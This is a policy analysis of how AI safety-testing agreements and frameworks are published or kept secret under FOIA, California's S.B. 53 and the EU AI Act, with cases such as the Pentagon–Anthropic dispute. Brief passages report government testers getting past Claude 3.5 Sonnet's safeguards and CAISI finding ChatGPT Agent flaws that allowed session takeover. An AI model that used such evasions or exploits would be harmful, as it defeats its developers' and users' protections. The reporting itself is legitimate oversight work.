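
The company can object to the release but cannot veto it. It can sue to stop the release, in a "reverse-FOIA" case, and a court will then decide whether the agency acted lawfully. The agency need not notify the company if it already intends to withhold the information, so the October refusal does not show whether officials asked any developer about disclosure or whether any developer objected.

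If a developer agreed to release its customers' names, the government would therefore have little basis for claiming Exemption 4, though it could still rely on national security or the 2015 cyber law. A developer might be willing to publish its terms but not its customers' names, so officials should ask about each separately instead of treating the company's wish for privacy as a reason to withhold the entire record.

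Since 2016, FOIA has also allowed an agency to withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Supreme Court did not apply this requirement in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper's request predated it. A plaintiff today can ask what harm would follow from publishing a particular sentence, although judges have not fully agreed on what counts as harm under Exemption 4.

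### How published rules protect secrets

California's S.B. 53 makes publication the default, but a developer may redact its safety framework or transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the type of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

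Suppose a developer's report contains the sentence "The model completed 14 of 20 attacks on simulated water-treatment systems." The developer could publish "The model completed [number removed] attacks on simulated [system removed]", with a note that the details would help attackers. Readers would know that the developer had tested the model's ability to carry out attacks and found something worth hiding. They couldn't tell whether the real score was 1 or 19, but an investigator could later compare the published version with the original.

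The developer first decides what to remove, and no official routinely checks that decision, so a company could label an embarrassing result a trade secret. The five-year rule makes this riskier for the company, because the attorney general could obtain the original during an investigation, but someone would first have to suspect a problem. Illinois reduces this weakness by giving auditors access to unredacted documents.

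Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use go only to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records act. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. A reader might learn that developers reported five incidents in a year, but not which companies had them.

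Under the EU's AI Act, the regulator can see much more but must keep it confidential. This duty, set out in Article 78, covers trade secrets, source code, public security and the integrity of investigations. Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. Executive Order 14409 promises American developers similar protections but leaves the details to the unpublished framework, whereas Article 78 is public. The act also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The White House framework has no known public list of this kind.

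People can request documents from EU institutions too. Under the EU's general law on access to documents, the Commission normally consults a company before releasing one the company wrote, unless it is already clear whether the document can be released. The Commission can withhold a document to protect commercial interests, but it must consider whether an overriding public interest favours disclosure, which FOIA's Exemption 4 does not require. European applicants still often lose, because the courts let the Commission presume that some types of investigation file are confidential as a whole.

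### One agreement, clause by clause

The differences are easier to see in a single document. Suppose CAISI signs an agreement with an invented developer, Larkfield. A journalist could request the agreement under FOIA. S.B. 53 and the AI Act would not govern it, so the last two columns apply their methods to the same content. In the California column, Larkfield publishes the text with redactions. In the EU column, a public rule sets out the general duties, and Larkfield gives its own information to the regulator. The entries are likely outcomes, since a court or regulator could disagree with some of them.

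| Clause | FOIA | California's method | The EU's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Access.** Larkfield will give CAISI each covered model 30 days before release. | Release | Publish | Publish |
| **2. Coverage.** A model is covered if it passes 60% of the tests in Annex A. | Release, but withhold the 60% if properly classified | Publish, redact the 60% and explain why | Publish the threshold and a list of covered models |
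| **3. Tests.** Annex A contains 200 hacking tasks. | Release the clause; withhold the annex if classified | Publish the clause; redact the tasks | Publish the duty to test; keep the tasks confidential |
| **4. Security.** CAISI will store the model at a named site, log all access and delete it after 14 days. | Release, but withhold the site | Publish, but redact the site | Publish the duties; keep the site confidential |
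| **5. Results.** CAISI will send Larkfield its findings within ten days. | Release the clause; findings may be exempt | Publish the clause and a summary of results | Publish the duty; send full results to the regulator |
| **6. Partners.** Larkfield will give early access to the 12 customers in Annex B. | Release the clause; the names are disputed | Publish the clause; redact the names | Publish any general criteria; keep the names confidential |
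| **7. Delay.** If CAISI finds a severe risk, Larkfield will postpone release by 21 days. | Release | Publish | Publish |
| **8. Confidentiality.** Neither side will disclose this agreement without the other's consent. | Release; the clause cannot override FOIA | Publish; the clause cannot cancel a legal duty to publish | Publish; the clause cannot keep information from the regulator |

Most of the agreement can be disclosed under all three methods. The secret parts are a score, an address, two annexes and the findings, which are already in a separate document. A reader could still learn when CAISI gets a model, how CAISI must protect it and what happens if CAISI finds a severe risk.

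CAISI cannot escape FOIA by promising Larkfield in the confidentiality clause that it will never release the agreement, because an agency cannot contract out of a statute. But the promise may count as the assurance of privacy described in *Argus Leader*, which would help Larkfield protect the commercial information it supplied. It would do much less to protect clause 4, which describes what CAISI must do. A better clause would promise confidentiality for listed items, such as the two annexes, and state that either side may publish the rest.

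Keeping the delay clause secret would do the most damage. If Larkfield announced a model for 1 June and released it on 22 June, outsiders could not tell whether CAISI had found a severe risk or the company had run late. Publishing the clause would let them ask whether CAISI had used it, though Larkfield might then worry that every ordinary delay would look like a failed test. Larkfield could address this by confirming, after releasing the model and fixing any flaw, whether CAISI had used the clause.

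### What a ruling or a published text would settle

The judge in Protect Democracy's case can read the withheld records in private, and the government must justify each exemption it claims. The judge could therefore order the release of part of the seven-page framework, with the rest redacted. Even three or four readable pages might show whether the framework covers open models, whether companies can run A/B tests during the review, who may see a model, and what protection a developer has if the government leaks it. The White House could also answer these questions at any time by publishing the text.

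How much a government win would settle depends on which exemption the judge upheld. A ruling on Exemption 1 alone would mean that officials had properly classified the framework, and the court might never consider whether the framework was working law. A ruling on Exemption 5 would matter more for future voluntary frameworks, because it could decide whether the executive branch may keep a finished, unclassified policy secret after sharing it with selected companies.

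CAISI's agreements would stay unpublished in either case. The narrowed request does not cover them, and the Commerce Department defendant is the Bureau of Industry and Security, not NIST. Someone would have to request them separately, though a ruling against the government would strengthen that request.

The legal basis for the framework might also remain unclear. The only record the government identified on that subject is the draft executive order from May, which has the best claim to protection under Exemption 5. Protect Democracy could win release of the framework's full text and still not learn which law, if any, the administration thinks allows it to choose who gets early access to a model.

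## Whether other rules and agreements can refer to a commitment

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state AI rules once it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have required California to give legal weight to agreements its legislators could not read.

The request is one example of cross-referencing, which takes three main forms. A law can let developers comply with another instrument instead of the law's own duties. Governments can reuse one agreement's terms in another, or pass findings between agreements. A developer can cite its agreement with a government in its public documents. In each case, someone outside the agreement has to rely on it.

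### Laws that accept another standard

S.B. 53 allows this for incident reports. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the section, California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rules. The document must meet two conditions:

- its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter;
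- its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

The federal document does not have to require any report to California. A developer that wants to use it declares this to the office, and California then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard. A developer that declares this and then fails to meet the standard breaks state law.

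Suppose federal guidance matched California's rules except that it asked for ordinary incident reports within 10 days instead of 15. A developer that had declared that it would follow the guidance and then reported on day 12 would violate S.B. 53, despite meeting California's own deadline. The guidance would therefore be enforceable under California law even though it was not enforceable under federal law. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and the office must revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions. The substitution covers only incident reporting, so the developer must still publish its safety framework.

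The EU's arrangement covers more duties. Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, until a European harmonised standard is published. Following such a standard would put them in a stronger position, because the regulator would presume that they had met the duties it covers.

The Commission had to assess the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice before providers could rely on it. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission published a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for that chapter. xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security, must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.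 After providers sign, the Commission monitors whether they follow the code.

The Commission suggests that providers outside the code do a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the code's. It warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta, which refused to sign the code, may therefore end up measuring itself against it, which is possible because the code is public.

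The EU changed part of this system in July 2026. Previously, as the European Commission explained, it could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would give the code general validity within the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the paragraph that allowed this. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the relevant duties, take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European AI Board, and publish its assessment. The new paragraph doesn't mention approval by implementing act. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, but the Commission's published assessment probably takes the place of approval.

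The same regulation contains another cross-reference, for high-risk AI systems. A system that meets certain conditions in the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products now counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Anyone can compare the two sets of requirements to check whether they are equivalent.

### Could California recognise the White House testing framework?

The unpublished White House framework can be checked against S.B. 53's conditions. The answers below are inferences from the statute's wording and what is publicly known about the framework, and no California authority has endorsed them.

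| Condition in S.B. 53 | What outsiders know | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| A federal law, regulation or guidance document | The framework is a voluntary document for developers | Possibly, as guidance |
| Standards for reporting critical safety incidents | The executive order asked for a way to classify models, give officials access and choose partners | Probably not met |
| Standards equivalent to California's, or stricter | The framework covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, while California also covers biological weapons and loss of control | Probably not met |
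| A purpose of assessing, detecting or mitigating catastrophic risk | Officials test whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks | Probably met for cyber risks |

The framework would most likely fail because it covers the wrong subject. Ropes & Gray's account of the executive order includes no duty on developers to report incidents. The order creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, but a flaw in a bank's software is different from an incident in which a model escapes its developer's control.

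If the seven-page text does contain a strict reporting rule, the White House could show it to California's officials in confidence so they could check that it was equivalent. The officials would then have to adopt a public regulation that refers to a secret document, although under California's general rules on regulations, an agency is normally expected to make such a document available. They would also need the White House to tell them about every amendment, since they must revoke the designation if the text no longer qualifies. If a developer broke the reporting rule, the attorney general would have to prove in court what the rule was.

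California therefore could not sensibly recognise the framework in its present form. The White House could solve the secrecy problem by publishing the reporting rule as a short guidance document and keeping everything else private. California would not need to see the benchmark, the threshold or the names of the trusted partners.

### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI wanted much broader recognition than S.B. 53 allows. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, sent Governor Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, the month before Newsom signed the bill. Lehane asked the state to consider developers compliant when they "sign onto" a framework like the EU code or "enter into" a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI's public post about the letter named CAISI as an example of such an agency.

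Lehane's best argument was that federal bodies can run tests that a state cannot, including those that need sensitive information and national security expertise. This is true, and California would gain little by building a weaker copy of CAISI. But S.B. 53 doesn't require California to test models, and a developer could give CAISI every model it makes without publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident.

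The proposal would also have rewarded developers for signing an agreement, whether or not they kept it. A developer that signed with CAISI and then supplied each model a month late would still have counted as compliant in California. Legislators could have fixed this by requiring proof that developers had kept their agreements, but they would have needed to know the terms.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds, objects that Lehane confused harmonisation with substitution. Harmonisation reduces duplicate paperwork while each authority keeps its own power to enforce. Under substitution, a company that complies with one framework automatically complies with another. The distinction is helpful, but S.B. 53's clause on incident reports does some of each. A developer follows the federal standard instead of California's, but California can still punish it for failing to do so.

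### Giving one developer another's terms

CAISI could offer a new partner the same terms it gave Anthropic without publishing anything, because its officials know what Anthropic agreed to. The new partner would have to trust those officials that the terms were the same. It could ask for a "most favoured" clause, which lets a party claim any better terms that a competitor later receives, but it would depend on CAISI to tell it when a competitor had received them.

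Published terms make it easier for other rules and agreements to refer to a commitment. A developer negotiating with the British government can read Google DeepMind's memorandum and ask for the same 36-month term. Researchers can also compare published commitments. CSIS cites work by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that compared several companies' safety frameworks with the EU code and found a great deal of alignment. Nobody outside CAISI's agreements with its five partners can compare their terms in this way.

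Defenders of private agreements can reply that different developers need different terms. For example, testers may need longer with an open model because its developer cannot recall it after release. If every agreement had to use the same terms, CAISI might get too little time with open models or waste time on closed ones.

They can also argue that cross-referencing discourages concessions. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the earlier example, offers CAISI 45 days of access because its launch is already running late. If the agreement is public, a legislator might write 45 days into a bill for the whole industry. Larkfield's competitors would be annoyed, and next time Larkfield would offer less. Meta's position under the EU code suggests that this fear is reasonable, since Meta is now measured against commitments that other companies accepted and it did not.

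This is a good argument for separate terms, but a weaker one for secret terms. A government can publish an agreement and state that it was designed for one company. A public law can also allow individual terms. Under the EU's 2026 regulation, a company that the AI Office is investigating over certain AI systems can offer commitments to fix the problem, and the office can make them binding on that company alone. Publication would still have some drawback, because a legislator could copy a term that Larkfield had meant as a one-off.

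### How the American and British institutes share findings

NIST announced in 2024 that the British institute would help with the feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies presumably accepted some sharing between the two institutes. NIST didn't specify in the announcement whether this covers full test results or only suggestions for improving a model.

Suppose CAISI finds that Larkfield's unreleased model can disable a type of industrial control system used in both countries. CAISI wants to warn UK AISI, which has its own agreement with Larkfield. Three questions then arise:

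1. Does Larkfield's agreement with CAISI allow officials to pass the finding to a foreign government?
2. Once UK AISI has the finding, must it follow CAISI's confidentiality terms, its own terms with Larkfield, or both?
3. Can UK AISI warn a British power company without asking Larkfield first?

If the two agreements differed, the institutes would have to follow the stricter one or ask Larkfield for permission. Getting permission might take an afternoon if Larkfield was helpful, and much longer if its lawyers were worried about lawsuits. The institutes' memorandum of April 2024 avoided this problem at first, because the planned joint test was on a publicly accessible model and would not need any developer's permission.

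The institutes later shared work on unreleased models. In November 2024 they published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its October release. It included the unflattering finding that American testers had got around the model's safeguards in most of their attempts. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 model followed in December. So confidential agreements can allow both sharing and publication, at least when the developer cooperates. The reports don't show what would have happened if either developer had objected.

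Anyone can answer some of these questions in advance by reading published laws. S.B. 53 lists who may receive incident reports from California's officials. The list includes the federal government but no foreign governments, so the officials could send a report to CAISI but apparently not directly to UK AISI.

The EU's 2026 regulation addresses a similar problem between two EU laws. Some AI systems are part of very large online platforms or search engines, so both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act apply to them. According to the regulation's preamble, officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This rule gives companies a good deal of control, but both they and the public can read it.

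Developers may also want to pass on findings themselves. CSIS notes that the EU code requires outside evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find suitable experts. A signatory might hope to use CAISI's tests to meet this requirement. The AI Office would need to see the methods and results to give the tests any weight, but the developer's agreement with CAISI might not allow it to share them.

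### When a developer cites its own agreement

Lehane's letter also shows how developers use government agreements to support their reputations. He wrote that OpenAI had announced its intention to sign the EU code and had "formally committed" to working with CAISI on evaluations of national security capabilities. Newsom's staff could read the code and later look for OpenAI on the Commission's public list of signatories. They could confirm from NIST's announcement that the CAISI agreement existed, but not what OpenAI had committed to do.

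The same problem affects system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the American and British institutes had tested the model before release for catastrophic risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. It left out the institutes' scores, how long they had to test the model, which version they received and whether they were worried by what they found.

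Company safety policies can be just as hard to check. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025 promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection. That month, Anthropic announced it was applying the third level to Claude Opus 4. The public therefore knew the promise applied but had no direct way to check whether Anthropic had sent the notice.

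References to government testing are more useful when they include details that the tester could contradict. In describing its 2025 security fixes, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. CAISI's staff would have noticed if OpenAI had invented the result. Joint reports like those of 2024 are more useful still, because readers can compare the developer's account with the testers'.

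State law may make some of these references more reliable. If a developer's transparency report under S.B. 53 falsely claimed that CAISI had tested a model, the developer could violate the law's ban on misleading statements. The attorney general could ask CAISI whether the test took place, even without seeing the whole agreement. But a true statement that "CAISI tested this model" would be legal even if the test lasted one afternoon.

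A developer may also control what the tester can publish. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and that this was not true of METR's other published reports. This shows that a developer has asked for this condition, but METR is a private organisation, and CAISI might not accept it. If CAISI's agreements contain an approval clause, readers should know about it, because they would interpret a favourable report differently if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

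### The rule for unregistered treaties

International law has dealt with a similar problem. Many people blamed the First World War partly on secret alliances, and after the war the League of Nations required its members to register their treaties. Under the League's Covenant, a treaty was not binding until its parties registered it.

The UN Charter sets a milder penalty. Article 102 requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. If they don't, no party can invoke the treaty before a UN body, such as the International Court of Justice. The treaty still binds the parties, as the court confirmed in 1994 in a case between Qatar and Bahrain.

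A legislature could apply the same idea to safety agreements. CAISI and Larkfield could keep their agreement private, and it would work as before. But Larkfield would have to publish the relevant terms before using the agreement to claim that it complied with a state law, to win a government contract or to defend itself in a lawsuit. This rule would have addressed OpenAI's request to California, because the company could have sought recognition of its agreement with CAISI by first showing the state what the agreement said.

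The comparison also shows how parties might avoid such a rule. Article 102 covers only agreements that bind states under international law, so governments often sign non-binding memoranda when they don't want to register a text. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are memoranda too. A rule for AI developers would therefore have to cover any agreement that a company relies on, whatever its title and whether or not it is legally binding.

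## Who consents to the terms, who can change them and who is left out

The forms of commitment differ in who must agree to create, change or end a duty. If Larkfield had to publish its terms before relying on them, outsiders could read the terms, but CAISI and Larkfield would still have written them.

| | To create the duty | To change it | To end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State statute** | The legislature and governor; companies can lobby | The same | The same, unless federal law overrides it |
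| **A company's own safety policy** | The company | The company | The company |
| **CAISI agreement** | CAISI and the developer | Ordinarily both | Probably either side, but the exit terms are unpublished |
| **White House testing framework** | Officials wrote the text; each developer decides whether to join | Probably officials alone | Presumably a developer can leave |
| **The Accord** | Each signatory | Presumably the signatories together | Any signatory can leave, since the text has no legal force |

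In principle, a company has far more control over an agreement than over a statute, because it can refuse, ask for other terms or leave. In practice, its control depends on what happens if it refuses. It is ordinary bargaining for the government to take its business elsewhere, but if officials use other powers to punish the refusal, the company may sign terms it would otherwise have rejected.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

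The best-documented refusal by a frontier developer was over how its model could be used, not over testing before release. The developer wanted to keep two restrictions on use that the government wanted to remove.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied on the contract because it could not enforce these limits by technical means or see directly how the department used the models.

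That autumn the department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law. It also offered to help the department switch to another supplier. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, which left little room for an individual exception.

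Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its affiliates and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential.

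Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process before imposing penalties and misused a statute about sabotage. The department had continued to pursue a contract with Anthropic even after the designation. Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but found that the penalties, which went much further than that, were illegal.

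The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines supply-chain risk to include the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, even without a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

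The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, finding that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. That reasoning protects officials from a free-speech claim, but it makes the ruling more worrying for a company that wants to negotiate. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

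Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once to put contractors that use Claude at risk. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in the department's work, though the D.C. ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

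The case is still pending. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

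The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about its own purchases. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the department depends on. An army needs to know that its software will work, which is a good reason to buy from someone else and perhaps to keep Claude out of software that contractors build for the military. But that need did not justify making contractors stop using Claude for unrelated work.

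The cost of refusing is hard to measure. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The court was sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation because investors had reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the exclusion. A start-up with one large government customer would be much less able to take that risk and might sign.

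Some of Anthropic's dealings with the government continued after its refusal, and by May it had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. But the dispute may have affected CAISI itself. Tom's Hardware reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. According to the Washington Post, White House officials had been worried about his ties to Anthropic.

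### The Fable restrictions and OpenAI's reported agreement

In June, the government restricted a frontier model without needing the developer's agreement. Ten days after President Trump signed the order calling for a voluntary testing framework, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protect Democracy states in its complaint that the government had never before used this export-control authority to control access to an AI model.

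The controls lasted only 18 days, but the 90-minute deadline left Anthropic almost no time to propose a narrower restriction, such as blocking particular users or disabling a feature. Officials may have needed to act quickly if they feared an imminent attack, and an emergency power would be little use if the company had to agree first. However, other developers would at least know from a published rule what could trigger a suspension and how to challenge one.

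Protect Democracy also alleges that in late June OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government to limit distribution of its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that it believes the claim but does not profess first-hand knowledge. The government's later index of withheld records lists messages to developers about trusted partners from 25 June onwards, which fits the alleged timing, but the published descriptions do not name OpenAI as a recipient.

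If the agreement exists, OpenAI may have agreed to the limits because it thought they were sensible, since a model that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers. It may also have wanted to avoid a directive like the one its competitor had just received. Either motive could have led to the same text, so outsiders would need to know who first proposed the limits and what officials said would happen if OpenAI refused.

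### How a voluntary review can become hard to refuse

A developer can feel pressure to join a voluntary review even if no official threatens it, because staying out may harm its reputation. Ropes & Gray draws a comparison with California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state. The firm thinks the scheme's standards could also influence what other customers expect.

Government contracts can spread a condition in the same way. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, for example, reaches contractors partly through a standard clause that covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract". According to National Law Review, it is unclear whether this includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. Some contractors may therefore stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

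A federal agency could write a similar clause requiring contractors to use only models that had been through the White House review. A contractor that wanted one AI model for its whole business would then use a reviewed model for its private work too. Industry guidance could have a comparable effect. If a banking regulator advised banks to prefer reviewed models, a bank might break no law by choosing another one, but it would have to justify the choice to its supervisor. In both cases, a developer could still legally decline the review, but it would lose customers. The executive order, as Ropes & Gray describes it, includes neither measure.

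The administration can reply that the order's section on frontier models rules out mandatory licensing. This protects developers, who could cite the clause if an official claimed that the order let the government withhold permission for a release. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section. It does not remove their powers under other laws, including the export-control authority they used against Anthropic ten days after the order, or stop an agency from preferring reviewed models when it buys software.

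Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the White House framework a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Whether that is accurate depends on whether a developer could realistically release a powerful model without taking part. The European Commission has told companies what to expect if they refuse to sign its code of practice, so Meta could weigh the consequences when it declined. The White House has published no equivalent statement.

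### How long a developer's own promise lasts

A developer that writes its own safety policy can weaken it without anyone else's agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outside observers said the revision weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification or impose a penalty.

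Anthropic made a more important change in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, which dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development.

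This argument is serious because if one company pauses and four continue, the public may face nearly the same danger and lose the more careful company's influence. But competitors were always likely to continue, and a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep. The change is therefore good evidence for rules that bind every developer.

The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, but the shared date alone is not evidence that the Pentagon caused the change. The Pentagon wanted to remove limits on how it could use Claude, while the pause promise concerned how Anthropic developed its models.

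S.B. 53 would not necessarily have prevented it, because a developer can weaken its published framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification. The developer does not need approval from California officials, and the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one. The rule also applies only to the framework published under the statute, so a company that keeps its most ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy may be able to change them without publishing or justifying the change.

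A bilateral agreement could make a promise somewhat harder to change. If Anthropic had put its pause promise in an agreement with CAISI, it would ordinarily have needed the centre's consent to remove the promise. The company could probably still have left the agreement, but it would have had to tell the government and might have lost the partnership's benefits. If the text were secret, though, the public might never learn that the company had asked to be released from its promise, or that officials had agreed.

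### Who saw the White House framework

The White House finished its framework before the largest developers had seen the details. The copy in the government's index is dated 31 July, and Semafor reported on 4 August, the day of the White House briefing, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details. This suggests that those four companies did not review a detailed draft, though developers may have influenced the framework in other ways. For example, the White House reportedly accepted their request to continue A/B testing.

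The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an Agence France-Presse report, lists six companies that reportedly attended the briefing: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The list doesn't include xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, but it may be incomplete. According to Semafor, officials planned a public event later that month to promote the framework, but told the companies that they would not publish it.

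Smaller companies and open-source developers were mostly absent from these discussions, according to Stan. Openness alone cannot explain their absence, because the AFP report describes Meta and Nvidia as developers of open models, and size is the more obvious difference.

It is unclear whether the reported exemption covers every open model. The AFP report, citing Axios, applies it to all of them and suggests that the aim is to help American companies compete with China. But the headline of Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, could mean either that all open models are exempt because they tend to be cheaper, or that an expensive open model would still need a review. A company planning to spend heavily on an open model would want to know which is correct before training it.

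### Whether unpublished terms favour large companies

A coalition of more than 25 members, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. According to Stan, the coalition argues that secrecy strengthens the largest AI companies.

An invited company could gain from the secrecy. It could schedule a release around the review, while a competitor would have to guess how long the review would take. It could design its security to meet the government's terms. It might also help choose the trusted partners that get early access to a model. Ropes & Gray warns that this could create a tiered system with significant effects on competition. For example, a hospital software company with early access could find and fix flaws in its products weeks before its competitors.

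Secrecy may also discourage uninvited companies from joining, as people in the industry told Semafor. This would be bad for safety as well as competition, because a company training its first very powerful model may have less experience testing models than OpenAI or Google.

A defender of the White House could reply that only a few companies build models powerful enough to need this review. Khan's count of about five American frontier developers supports this. It may have made sense to brief those companies first, and a small developer loses little by being unable to read rules that will never apply to it.

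The review could put the large companies at a disadvantage. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that a voluntary framework for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. An exempt competitor could release an open model immediately while OpenAI waited for officials to finish their review. Large companies may therefore bear most of the delay, even if they know more about the rules.

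The defence works better for private briefings than for a permanently unpublished text, because the number of frontier developers can change and a new company has to plan its security and release dates before its model reaches the threshold. The trusted partners come from a much larger group than the developers. A regional bank or a small security company may never train a frontier model but could benefit greatly from early access to one. If the White House published the criteria for partners, these companies could apply, while the five developers could keep their technical discussions private.

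To join the review, a foreign developer, such as a French company, would have to submit an unreleased model to a process run by the NSA, an American intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray expects that this could raise national security concerns in the developer's home country. Such a company might therefore decline even if it were invited on the same terms as OpenAI.

### Negotiation without the public

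Most people affected by frontier AI are neither developers nor potential trusted partners. Rost uses two ideas from political philosophy to examine whether they have any say. The first is legitimacy, which requires reasons that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. The second is non-domination, a term from Philip Pettit. People are dominated when someone has the power to interfere in their lives and they cannot effectively challenge it, even if that person usually behaves well.

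Rost compares six forms of AI governance and rates developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on both counts. Government officials and company executives negotiated the 2023 White House commitments without public deliberation or legislative authorisation. Companies could later revise their own policies without consulting the people the changes might affect.

These ratings are the judgment of one researcher, Rost, who also designed the framework behind them. He acknowledges that another analyst might rate borderline cases differently, and he wants independent researchers to test the results. Regardless of his scale, the text of the 2023 commitments was public from the start, which shows that publishing a text does not by itself give the public a part in writing it.

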